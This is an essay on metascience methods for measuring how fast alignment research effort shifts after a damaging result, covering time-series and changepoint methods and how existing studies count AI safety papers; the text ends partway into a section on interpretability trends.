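# Measuring how fast alignment research effort moves after a damaging result

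## What counts as a shift in research effort

Alignment research is technical work to keep the behavior of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values, even when conditions change or somebody tries to make the systems misbehave. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) treats it as a core part of AI safety, which also includes company processes and government standards. Alignment researchers pursue many methods at once. A damaging result is a published finding that lowers the expected value of one of these methods, such as a failed replication, a loss to a simple baseline or a demonstrated flaw. Researchers, funders and laboratories may then move their effort elsewhere immediately, slowly or not at all. Nobody appears to have directly measured how fast this happens in alignment research.

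How fast effort moves matters partly because the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that technical AI safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full-time. If 60 full-time researchers spent an extra year on a method that had already failed, the field would lose a tenth of that year's labour.

A field can also drop a method too soon. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cut back their basic work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after disappointing tests. SAEs are networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally an understandable concept. The researchers warned, however, that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in the method from fixable ones.

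The standard example of giving up too soon concerns the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. In the usual account, gastroenterologists dropped the theory after 1954, when Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs. His staining method was unsuitable for these bacteria, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory only in the 1980s. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) still gives roughly this account.

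In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". The sample depends on how a medical database indexed old papers, so it may have missed some work on bacteria, but the gap is large. Researchers seem to have left the bacterial theory before the result that supposedly drove them out, and a count of papers starting in 1954 would not have shown this.

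### Effort, attention and the starting date

Research effort means the researcher time, money and computing that go into a topic. Outsiders usually see only research attention, which means papers, citations, forum posts and other visible traces of interest. An indicator is any observable series used as a stand-in for effort, such as the monthly number of preprints on a topic (papers posted publicly before peer review, or without it). Effort and attention can move in opposite directions. For example, a method under attack may collect more citations and posts than ever while its developers are moving to other projects.

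The measurement also needs a start date, which can be hard to choose. An unsuccessful attempt that nobody wrote up leaves no record, as *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) points out. A team that learned of a problem from its own experiments may have moved on months before anyone published it, which makes the lag from publication to response too short, or even negative. Damaging results can also arrive in clusters. Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course, and parallel negative results from other groups helped persuade them. The lag before their decision could be measured from any of those papers.

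Failed replications in particular may be scarce in alignment. In a pilot study by Navaie, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small, only one person coded the papers, and a paper usually appears before anyone else could have replicated it.

### Four responses behind one count

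After a damaging result, researchers can leave the topic, repair the method, study why it failed or carry on unchanged. A monthly count of papers on the method doesn't separate these responses, so a fall in the count alone isn't enough to conclude that people have left.

Changing research direction can hurt a researcher's career. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that when a researcher's specialisation rises by one standard deviation, each paper from that period receives about 25% more citations. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who change discipline are penalised as early as doctoral admissions, before they have much of a reputation to lose, and that those who enrol are less likely to graduate. Switching alignment methods is a much smaller change than switching disciplines, so these findings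 probably overstate the penalty for it. Still, they give researchers some reason to patch a method before dropping it.

Attempts to repair a failed approach and post-mortems on it both produce papers. *Perspectives on Negative Research Results in Pervasive Computing* (2022), written for another branch of computer science, advises researchers whose project seems headed for failure to change direction or methodology early, gather what insight they can, and publish the negative result if the failure comes late. Publishing that result adds to the paper count for the topic that failed.

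Counting every paper about a method can show a rise in effort when work on developing the method has fallen. Suppose ten papers a month are published about a method, all of them developing it. After a damaging result, the developers publish six a month, and critics publish five on what went wrong. The count rises from ten to eleven, although development work has fallen by 40%. To see the difference, somebody has to read at least the abstracts and record what each paper does with the method.

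One team can also respond in several ways at once. Smith and colleagues turned to other research topics, kept SAEs as a tool, and encouraged others to investigate and fix the method's limitations. The post in which they announced this also adds to the number of posts about SAEs.

*Scientific Utopia* (2012), a paper on incentives in academic research, describes two reasons researchers can carry on unchanged after a damaging result. When a follow-up study deliberately changes the original design and then fails, readers dismiss it as not having tested the original phenomenon. Other researchers never come across the correction. Alignment researchers can easily dismiss a failure, since a method that fails on one task or model might still work on another.

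There is some evidence that scientists are slow to change direction after being denied a grant. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared scientists who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one, and measured changes of direction by keyword overlap between their earlier and later papers. Over ten years, it found little sign that those who missed the grant moved away from their earlier topics. But being denied a grant isn't evidence against a method, so a damaging result might well have a larger effect on what scientists study.

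### Onset lag, half-time and size

The onset lag is the time from the damaging result to the first change in an indicator. The half-time is the time from the result until half of the eventual change has happened. The size of the shift is the eventual change, usually expressed as a percentage of the indicator's level before the result.

The half-time depends on the eventual size of the change, so nobody can state it with confidence until the series has settled. This makes it hard to measure in recent cases. Suppose monthly papers fall from 40 to 30 over six months. If they stay at 30, the half-time is the time they took to reach 35. If they later fall to 20, the half-time is six months. The onset lag is hard to measure for a different reason. Monthly counts fluctuate, so it takes statistical methods to decide which dip is the first real one.

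### From reading a result to publishing the next paper

A researcher reads the damaging result, changes plans, starts a new project, posts a preprint and eventually presents the work at a conference. Each step adds a delay. There seem to be no good measurements of these delays in alignment research, so we have to use figures from neighbouring fields.

A researcher may read a damaging result within a day or never read it. Changing plans takes longer if the researcher has promised results to a funder, supervises a student halfway through a thesis, or wants to see whether a second group finds the same thing.

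*An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) gives planning figures for project length, drawn from a mostly undergraduate team that reimplemented existing machine-learning models. At 15 hours a week, an experienced team could expect to take 2.5 to 3 months per model, and a team with two newcomers for every experienced member 5 to 6.5 months. Full-time researchers would work faster, but original research runs into dead ends that reimplementation does not. The figures suggest that a project takes months rather than weeks, but they probably can't support a more precise estimate.

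Formal publication can take far longer. *Bake off redux* (2023), a comparison of algorithms for classifying time series, gives its own timeline. Its authors began in 2021, ran experiments in 2022 and submitted to a journal in April 2023. They withdrew the paper after an eight-month review, and the final version appeared online in April 2024. The preprint dates from April 2023, so a preprint count would have included the work a year before a journal count did. In a larger sample, *Is there any measurable benefit in publishing preprints* (2014) found a median of 231 days between preprint and publication for one biology journal.

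Conferences are usually quicker than journals. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) tentatively suggests that computer scientists who submit to conferences therefore have less need to post preprints. If so, preprint counts would miss some conference work. But each large machine-learning conference takes papers only once a year, so a project that finishes just after a deadline has to wait or go elsewhere, and a single conference's count changes only once a year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which classified the papers accepted at three large conferences, warns that its counts leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research.

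The effect of project length is easy to write down. Let s(t) be the number of projects that start in month t, and let p(d) be the share of projects that take d months. If every project ends in one paper, the number of papers in month t is

y(t) = Σ_d p(d) · s(t − d)

For each possible duration d, some fraction of the projects that started d months ago need exactly d months. Adding up those projects over all durations gives this month's number of papers. Each month's papers therefore reflect decisions from many earlier months.

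Say 40 projects on a method start every month. On the day of the damaging result, starts halve to 20 and stay there. Project durations are spread evenly between 3 and 9 months, so rounding each one up to a whole month makes p(d) one sixth for every d from 4 to 9.

| Months after the result | Project starts per month | Papers per month | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 40 | none |
| 4 | 20 | 36.7 | −8% |
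| 6 | 20 | 30 | −25% |
| 8 | 20 | 23.3 | −42% |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | −50% |

The researchers in this example reacted instantly, yet their papers show nothing for three months and the half-time is six.

Now suppose they hesitate, and starts fall evenly from 40 to 20 over the first six months. Papers again begin to fall after month 3, but they are down only about 6% at month 6 and a quarter at month 9, and they settle at month 15. In noise-free data the onset lag would be about the same for the instant response and the hesitant one. The half-time separates them, at six months against nine. (In real data the hesitant response would probably also seem to start later, because a drop of two or three papers a month is hard to see.)

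The average delay of the change in papers equals the average delay of the change in project starts plus the average project length. With hesitation, that is three months plus six, or nine months. Someone who knows how long projects usually take can therefore subtract that length from the delay in papers to estimate when people changed their plans.

The rule depends on teams finishing the projects they start, and on projects taking as long after the result as before it. If half the teams scrapped their unfinished projects on day zero, the number of papers would halve at once. If teams instead rushed to publish work they no longer wanted to continue, the number would rise before it fell.

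### Counts against shares

A topic's share is its count divided by the whole field's count for the same period. If a method accounts for 40 of a field's 400 monthly papers, and a year later for 44 of 550, its count has risen by 10% but its share has fallen by a fifth, from 10% to 8%.

Some machine-learning conferences have grown at about this pace. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR, one of the fastest-growing, expanded roughly nineteenfold between 2017 and 2025, from 198 papers, or about 44% a year. With that much growth, a rising count of papers on a method is weak evidence that researchers still believe in it.

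A falling share can also mislead, because the number of papers may still be rising. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify papers from ten AI conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Work on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% of these safety papers to 32.5%, but grew from about 19 papers to about 417. Its share of all accepted papers also rose, from about 0.3% to about 2.1%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, although the number of papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight.

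The 2020 shares are unstable because they rest on so few papers, as Silva notes, and they also depend on how safety is defined. Silva links the fall in interpretability's share to the spread of chat models, which drew researchers towards safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), so a damaging result isn't needed to explain it.

In the invented example, the method would have had 55 papers if it had kept pace with its field, so it is 11 short. Perhaps nobody left and the newcomers chose other subjects, or perhaps half of the original researchers left and newcomers more than replaced them. The totals fit both explanations, but people who knew the method responded to the bad news very differently in each. Distinguishing the two explanations requires following individual authors from one year to the next.

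## Estimating the date of a change

Monthly paper counts are noisy, so to date a response, an analyst has to estimate what the count would have been without the damaging result and then find the month when the actual count diverged from that estimate. Statisticians in medicine, economics and climate science have developed several tools for this, which differ mainly in how much the analyst must assume before looking at the data.

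### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series extends the trend from before an event and measures how far the later data depart from it. For papers on a topic, a simple version is

log E[y_t] = a + b·t + c·1(t ≥ T + L) + log N_t

Here E[y_t] is the expected number of papers in month t, T is the date of the damaging result, L is the onset lag and N_t is the field's total. The expression 1(t ≥ T + L) equals 0 before month T + L and 1 from then on. Because of the log N_t term, the rest of the formula describes the topic's share of the field, with b as its monthly growth and c as the size of the step. If c is −0.22, the share drops to e^−0.22, or about 80%, of what it would have been under the earlier trend.

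Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, apply the method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They used 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, each between 600 and 1,100, and estimated that admissions fell by 11%. They set the lag to zero because earlier evidence suggested that the acute risks of smoke fade quickly after exposure ends. There seems to be no comparable evidence on how fast alignment researchers react, so L has to be estimated from the data.

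A damaging result might slow a topic's growth without causing a sudden drop. Adding the term d·(t − T − L)·1(t ≥ T + L) to the model allows for this, where d is the change in monthly growth. The bracket counts months from the break, so c is the gap between the two trend lines at the break. Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally multiplied the indicator by t, which makes c the gap at month zero, possibly years before the event. They corrected the formula in a corrigendum (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020).

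An analyst can estimate L by fitting the model once for every plausible lag, say from −6 to 18 months, and choosing the lag with the highest log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed counts are under the fitted model. The 95% interval contains every lag whose log-likelihood is within about 3.7 of the maximum. This cut-off comes from large-sample theory for break dates and is wider than the 1.92 used for an ordinary parameter. If the log-likelihood peaks at −140.0 for a lag of five months and stays above −143.7 only for lags from one to eleven months, the estimate is five months and the interval is one to eleven.

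Cruz, Bender and Ombao (2017), in *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data*, ran this kind of search on patient satisfaction in four hospital units that formally adopted a new nursing system in July 2010. The best-fitting dates were January, February, May and July 2010. An early effect is plausible because trainees had joined the units six months before the official start. But the search returns a best date even when a series has no break, and the two units with the earliest dates showed no statistically significant change in level or slope, so those dates may not mark real changes.

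Many responses are also gradual, so a step fits them poorly. In the earlier example where researchers instantly halved their project starts, papers fell gradually from 40 to 20 a month between months 3 and 9. The best-fitting step is near the middle of that decline, around month 6, so the estimated L would be close to the half-time and about three months later than the true onset. A ramp would fit better, but it adds another date to estimate, and most topics probably have too few papers to locate both ends of the ramp.

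### Searching for a break without the event date

Fitting a step at the date of the damaging result can mislead when the number of papers changed at some other time. Suppose a topic has 40 papers a month for two years and 32 a month afterwards, and the result appears six months after the drop. The average for the 30 months before the result is 38.4, so the fitted step is a fall of 17%, which the result can't have caused.

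Changepoint detection estimates when a series changed without using the event date. When the date of a possible change is known, economists traditionally use the Chow test. They fit one model to the whole series and separate models before and after the date, then check whether the split reduces the errors by more than chance would. When the date is unknown, they can repeat the test at every permissible date and keep the largest value, called the sup-F statistic (*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*, 2021).

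Keeping the largest of many values makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to be higher. For a single parameter and a date chosen in advance, the usual 1% threshold is 6.63. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lecture slides, gives 12.16 for a search over unknown dates.

A break that passes this higher threshold and falls just after the damaging result is stronger evidence than a step fitted to the result's date, because the search could have picked another month. How much stronger depends on what counts as "just after". Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the series, which leaves 42 candidate months out of 60. If an unrelated break were equally likely in any of them, it would fall in a given three-month window 7% of the time and a given twelve-month window 29% of the time. An analyst who counts any date in the following year as a match therefore learns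 fairly little from finding one.

Piehl, Cooper and colleagues (2003), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in the Evaluation of Programs*, used a test for a break at an unknown date to evaluate a Boston programme against youth homicide, which had no control group and no exact start date. They found a break shortly after the programme was unveiled, when homicide incidents fell by about 60%. Most damaging results in alignment would probably have a smaller effect, which would be harder to detect.

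A series can also have several breaks. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) classifies the algorithms by how they score the fit of each segment, search through possible break dates and limit the number of breaks. The limit is necessary because every extra break improves the fit. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, use penalties to limit the number. Under one of these penalties, a break that changes only the level has to raise twice the log-likelihood by at least 2·log N, where N is the number of observations, because it adds two parameters, its date and the new level. For 60 months, that minimum is about 8.2.

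These methods often find too many breaks. Shi and colleagues warn that an algorithm that allows only flat segments will split steady growth into a series of steps. Autocorrelation, meaning that neighbouring months resemble each other, also produces false breaks. Paper counts could easily be autocorrelated, for instance because one large project yields papers over several months. Romano and Rigaill (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warn that default settings can substantially overestimate the number of changes in such data. Even a prominent break can disappear after correcting for autocorrelation. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) finds no strong evidence for a suspected surge in global warming around 2015 once the model includes it.

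An ordinary significance test comparing the averages on either side of a detected break can't confirm that the break is real, because the algorithm picked that date for its large difference. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) demonstrates the problem with 100 simulated points and one real break. An algorithm tuned to find two breaks returned the real one and a spurious one, and the ordinary test gave both a small p-value. Under a corrected test, only the real one had a small p-value. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, offer a more powerful correction that tests for a change near the estimated date rather than exactly at it, which is usually more useful for research trends.

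### Bursts

Burst detection finds periods when a topic is unusually popular. In *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002), Kleinberg treats a topic as switching between a normal state and a high state, with a penalty for entering the high state so that short flurries don't count as bursts. For conference papers, which arrive in batches, he uses the fraction of titles that contain a given word. The end of a burst roughly dates the drop in interest.

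In Kleinberg's conference analysis, a word's share in the high state is twice its long-run average. A topic whose share falls from 10% to 8% stays well below that, so at this setting the method suits booms and collapses better than moderate shifts. The method also picks up changes in wording. The words "data" and "base" had bursts in database conference titles in the late 1970s, largely because many authors still wrote "database" as two words. If alignment researchers renamed a method, the old name's burst would end even though the work continued.

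### Control topics and event studies

A topic's share can fall after a damaging result for reasons unrelated to that result. A control series helps to estimate how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Suppose the target topic's share falls from 10% to 8%, a relative fall of 20%, while the share of comparable topics falls from 5% to 4.5%, a relative fall of 10%. If the target had followed the controls, it would have ended at 9%. Its actual share of 8% is about 11% lower than that (1 − 8/9), so the estimated fall relative to the controls is 11%.

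This assumes that the outside influence shrinks every topic's share by the same proportion. If it instead took half a percentage point from each topic, the target would have ended at 9.5% and the relative fall would be 16%. The proportional version seems more natural for topics of different sizes, and the log formula implies it.

The damaging result must also not affect the control topics. This is hard to ensure in a small field, because researchers who abandon a method have to work on something else. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the controls' 4.5% come from papers by people who left the target. Without those papers, the controls would have fallen to 4.3%, and the relative fall would be only 7%. Good control topics are subject to the same trends as the target, but the target's researchers are unlikely to move to them.

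Difference-in-differences compares the before-and-after change in two series and assumes that their trends were parallel before the event. *The use of segmented regression for evaluation of an interrupted time series* contrasts this with an interrupted time series that includes a control group, which allows different earlier trends but needs many regular observations on both sides of the event. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) think the choice between such designs has received too little attention. In *Are We in Control?*, they used simulations to compare both designs with two alternatives: modelling the gap between the series, and using the control as an explanatory variable.

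An event study pools many cases. Each topic i has its own event month T_i, and the analyst renumbers the months so that every event falls at zero:

log E[y_it] = a_i + g_t + Σ_k d_k·1(t − T_i = k)

Here a_i is the topic's usual level, g_t is the effect of whatever affected all topics in calendar month t, and d_k is the average departure k months from the event, relative to a baseline such as the month before it. Unaffected topics, matched to the affected ones on earlier size and growth, help estimate g_t. The d_k after the event show the response month by month, and those before it should be close to zero. If they are already falling at k = −6, the topics were probably declining anyway or researchers had heard the news early.

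FORRT's *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer*, an online tool from a group that collects replication attempts, uses this design for citations by year. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) adds matched control studies. Alignment may have too few well-dated damaging results for the same approach. When the events come at different times and their effects build up slowly, the plain version of the model can also bias the d_k, because it partly uses topics that have already had their event as controls for later ones.

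### How many months a detection takes

Suppose a topic averages 40 papers a month before the damaging result and 32 afterwards, and the analyst compares n months on each side. If the monthly counts are independent and Poisson-distributed, the variance of each equals its mean, so the difference between the two totals has an expected value of 8n and a standard deviation of √(72n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size when the expected difference is about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for 80% power). Setting 8n equal to 2.8·√(72n) gives n ≈ 8.8, or about nine months on each side.

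This is close to a best case. The same calculation gives much longer periods under other assumptions:

| Situation | Months needed on each side |
|---|---|
| Fall from 40 to 32, no trend | 9 |
| Same fall, variance twice the mean | 18 |
| Same fall, with a straight-line trend to estimate | 36 |
| Fall from 10 to 8, no trend | 36 |
| Fall from 40 to 32, measured against a control that falls from 20 to 18 | 92 |

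Allowing for a trend requires much more data because a step down and a gradual decline look alike in a short series. The last row matches the shares in the control example if the field has 400 papers a month. In that row, the control reduces the effect from 20% to 11% and adds noise. Even with a control large enough to add almost no noise, the comparison would need about 32 months. An uncorrected comparison can therefore reach significance years before a corrected one, although its result is less useful.

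The later nine months also start only after the fall is complete. In the earlier example of an instant response, papers took nine months to settle at their new level, so a clean comparison would be possible only after about a year and a half.

Detecting a fall is still easier than dating it. Hansen's slides give the economist Jushan Bai's formula for the uncertainty of a break date. In the simplest case, the 95% interval extends in each direction by 11 times the variance of the noise, divided by the square of the change in level. For a fall in the monthly count from 40 to 32, with an average variance of 36, that is 11 × 36/64, or about six months either way. A fall from 40 to 20 could be dated to within about a month. More years of data hardly narrow the interval, because only the months around the break help date it. So for moderate falls, monthly counts probably can't distinguish researchers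 who reacted in two months from researchers who took six.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Hansen estimated that a forecasting model for American GDP had a break in the last quarter of 1980, and Bai's formula gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that Bai's intervals are too short for small and moderate breaks. Their method gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which didn't contain the estimated date. The break may not have been real, since its p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106 when Hansen replaced the large-sample approximation with a simulation.

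### Annual conference counts

Suppose the number of papers a conference accepts on a topic falls from 40 a year to 32. The arithmetic is the same as before, but with years in place of months. Detecting the fall takes about nine years of data before it and nine after, and the field will have changed greatly by then.

Larger annual totals make a change easier to detect but don't help much with dating it. Forty papers a month make 480 a year, and comparing that total with a year of 384 gives about 90% power. But two totals aren't enough to identify an earlier trend or to tell whether the counts are noisier than Poisson. A change at any time between two deadlines also produces the same two totals, so the onset lag stays uncertain by up to a year. An abrupt drop in the middle of a calendar year gives annual totals of 480, 432 and 384, which look like a gradual decline over two years.

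Combining data from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences, helps date a change because their deadlines usually fall around September, January and May, which gives a reading about every four months. Each conference needs its own baseline in the model because they accept different mixes of papers.

### Problems with the counts and the dates

Deadlines affect preprints too, since many authors post a paper around the time they submit it. With deadlines every four months, one nine-month window can contain two of them and the next window three. An analyst can compare the same calendar months in different years, or add seasonal terms to the model as Lopez Bernal and colleagues did for hospital admissions. Using the topic's share of all papers in the field also helps, because a deadline raises the field's total along with the topic's count.

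Paper counts probably vary more than a Poisson model assumes, for example because a laboratory may release several papers on one method in the same week. This overdispersion makes uncorrected standard errors too small, so analysts usually scale them up. Choices like this can change the conclusion. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 190 published series and found that pairs of methods disagreed on statistical significance in 4% to 25% of comparisons.

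The most recent months are often incomplete, because databases take time to add papers and assign topics. If a database has indexed only 80% of last month's papers, a steady 40 papers a month appears to drop to 32, the same fall as in the example above. Using shares instead of counts corrects this only if the missing papers are spread evenly across topics. Dropping the latest months is safer, as is saving copies of the database at intervals to measure how much each month's count grows later. Even with complete data, changepoint tests have little power near the end of a series.

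The choice of event date can also create a false finding. When several damaging results appear close together, an analyst who has already seen the series may pick the one that came just before the biggest dip. With five candidate papers and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 23% if the tests were independent. It is lower for papers published close together, because their tests use nearly the same data. The best protection is to write down the damaging result, the range of lags and the control topics before downloading any counts.

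A written plan can still be wrong. *Interrupted time series study found mixed effects*, which examined pregnancy outcomes after Bavaria's smoke-free law, had a registered protocol, but its original model would have led to different conclusions. Several other measures in 2004 had caused a large break in the data, which dominated the estimate of the trend before the law. The researchers changed the model and disclosed the change. Readers of a comparable alignment study would want to see both models' results.

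## Publication counts and the existing studies of AI safety papers

The calculations so far took the monthly paper counts as given, but those counts depend on which papers are judged to belong to a topic. That decision can change the size of a measured shift or even reverse it. In existing studies, safety's share ranges from 2% of all AI research to 16% of large companies' papers on generative AI, mostly because the studies define safety differently and search different collections.

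### How classification errors distort a trend

Any way of sorting papers, whether by word list, by hand or by language model, makes two kinds of error. Its recall r is the fraction of relevant papers that it finds, and its false-positive rate f is the fraction of irrelevant papers that it lets in. If a field publishes N_t papers in month t, and y_t of them are about the topic, the measured count is

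m_t = r·y_t + f·(N_t − y_t)

Missed papers distort a measured decline less than false positives do. If f is zero and r stays the same, the count is a fixed fraction of the true number, so a 50% fall in papers appears as a 50% fall in the count. False positives make the fall look smaller because they remain in the count when the number of real papers drops. Suppose a topic drops from 40 to 20 of a field's 400 monthly papers, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The count falls from 54 to 37, or by 31%. If the field also grows to 550 papers, the count falls only to 44.5, or by 18%.

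Recall can also change over time. If it falls from 90% to 84% because researchers start using a new name for a method, the count drops by 7% even though nobody has changed topic. An analyst can check for this by finding relevant papers some other way and measuring recall separately before and after the damaging result. With 100 papers per period, a recall of 90% would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the check could not reliably detect small shifts.

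### Keywords, citations, people and language models

Keyword searches are easy to run and repeat, but they return many irrelevant papers. As Silva notes, "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up images. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and tested them on 225 papers, split equally among safety, ethics and neither. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%. The 91% is probably too high, since the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false-positive rate is probably lower in the full collection, where the two lists together matched only 12% of the 102,329 conference papers.

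Roytburg and Miller then had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the papers that passed the keyword filter, and it rejected 46% of them. The rejection rate was 2% at ICLR, 47% at NeurIPS and 65% among papers from the language-processing conferences. A count based on keywords alone could therefore rise just because the language-processing conferences had grown.

Citation clustering finds relevant papers without word lists. An algorithm groups papers by the citations between them, and an analyst picks the groups that look relevant. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used this approach in an early study of robustness, interpretability and reward learning (where a model learns what its objective should be). Clustering should handle changes in vocabulary well, because authors who rename a method still cite earlier papers on it. But papers that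 attack a method cite much of the same work as papers that develop it, so a cluster can keep growing even as researchers stop developing the method.

People can make finer distinctions, but slowly. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works. This gave them 2,783 candidates in total, and they kept 383 after screening and reading.

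Nobody could read the abstracts for a whole field every month, but it is practical for one method. At 40 papers a month, two years of abstracts come to 960, which would take one person about 80 hours at five minutes each.

Recent studies rely on language models because they can read tens of thousands of abstracts. Silva had a model sort every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva instructed the model to keep uncertain cases as safety or ethics. Another model then read the candidates more closely and removed those that dealt with safety or ethics only in passing, which left 2,182 of 3,172 safety candidates.

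Silva tested the labels by repeating both steps on samples with a model from a different family. The two sets of labels agreed on 98% of papers in the first step and 85% in the second. Most candidates pass the second step, so two models would often agree there by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46 in the second step (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A person then checked the papers on which the models disagreed, which would have missed mistakes that both models made.

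### Counts of the whole literature

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET, has the broadest counts. ETO's *Documentation* describes a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, and a trained classifier picks out those on AI safety. Three editions of the results cover overlapping periods:

| Period | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share with an American author |
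|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | no worldwide figure | 21% |

The first two rows come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The last row uses ETO's current country tables, in which 11,829 articles with an American author make up 21% of the total, so the total is about 56,000.

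Growth of 312% in five years is about 33% a year. But both earlier editions put safety at about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI was also growing quickly. The definition is deliberately very broad, and the safety clusters that ETO highlights include gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

Some of the growth may come from the classifier. ETO trained it on approximate labels generated by simple rules, each of which was right at least 74% of the time when it labelled a paper. Most of the rules seem to have relied on keywords, but ETO also mentions publication year as a useful clue. A rule that treats recent papers as more likely to be about safety would build part of the upward trend into the labels.

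The American share is an example of a false trend. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. The number fell to 11,829 in the next edition, which drops 2018 and adds 2024. That change should have raised the number unless American output was lower in 2024 than in 2018, which is very unlikely because the same tables show American output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024.

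Changes to the data almost certainly caused the fall. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports a revision of the records that link authors to organisations and countries. Joining the three editions into one series would therefore make it look as if Americans were rapidly leaving AI safety.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their hand-picked papers by the risk each one addresses. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and they put their examples of interpretability research under "lack of monitoring". They found increasing growth since 2016, but their categories don't correspond to alignment methods, and their search ended on 1 November 2023.

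### Two studies of conference papers

Two more recent studies use a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems. The three-conference study mentioned earlier used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2%. Silva covered 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, from those three conferences, another general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics.

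| Year | Safety papers, three-conference study | Safety papers, Silva |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not covered |

The shares match closely, and both studies show a jump between 2023 and 2024. The number of safety papers roughly doubled each year from 2020 to 2025, which is much faster growth than in ETO's broader data.

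The match is a little less reassuring than it looks. About 61% of Silva's 2025 papers came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Both studies also used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly the same four classes, so they may make the same mistakes.

Roytburg and Miller used a different model and a broader definition of safety than Silva did. Silva compared the labels for papers that appear in both collections. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's first step had put only 27% in the safety class, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics. Silva attributes the gap to the broader definition, which includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and all work on explaining models.

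I don't think any of this puts the growth itself in doubt, since it appears in every collection.

 

Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the three-conference study had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. With so many newcomers, a change of direction by a few dozen specialists could easily go unnoticed in the totals.

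### Whether interpretability lost ground

The two conference studies seem to show opposite trends for interpretability. The group that contains it fell from 56% to 33% of Silva's safety papers between 2020 and 2025. In the three-conference study, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

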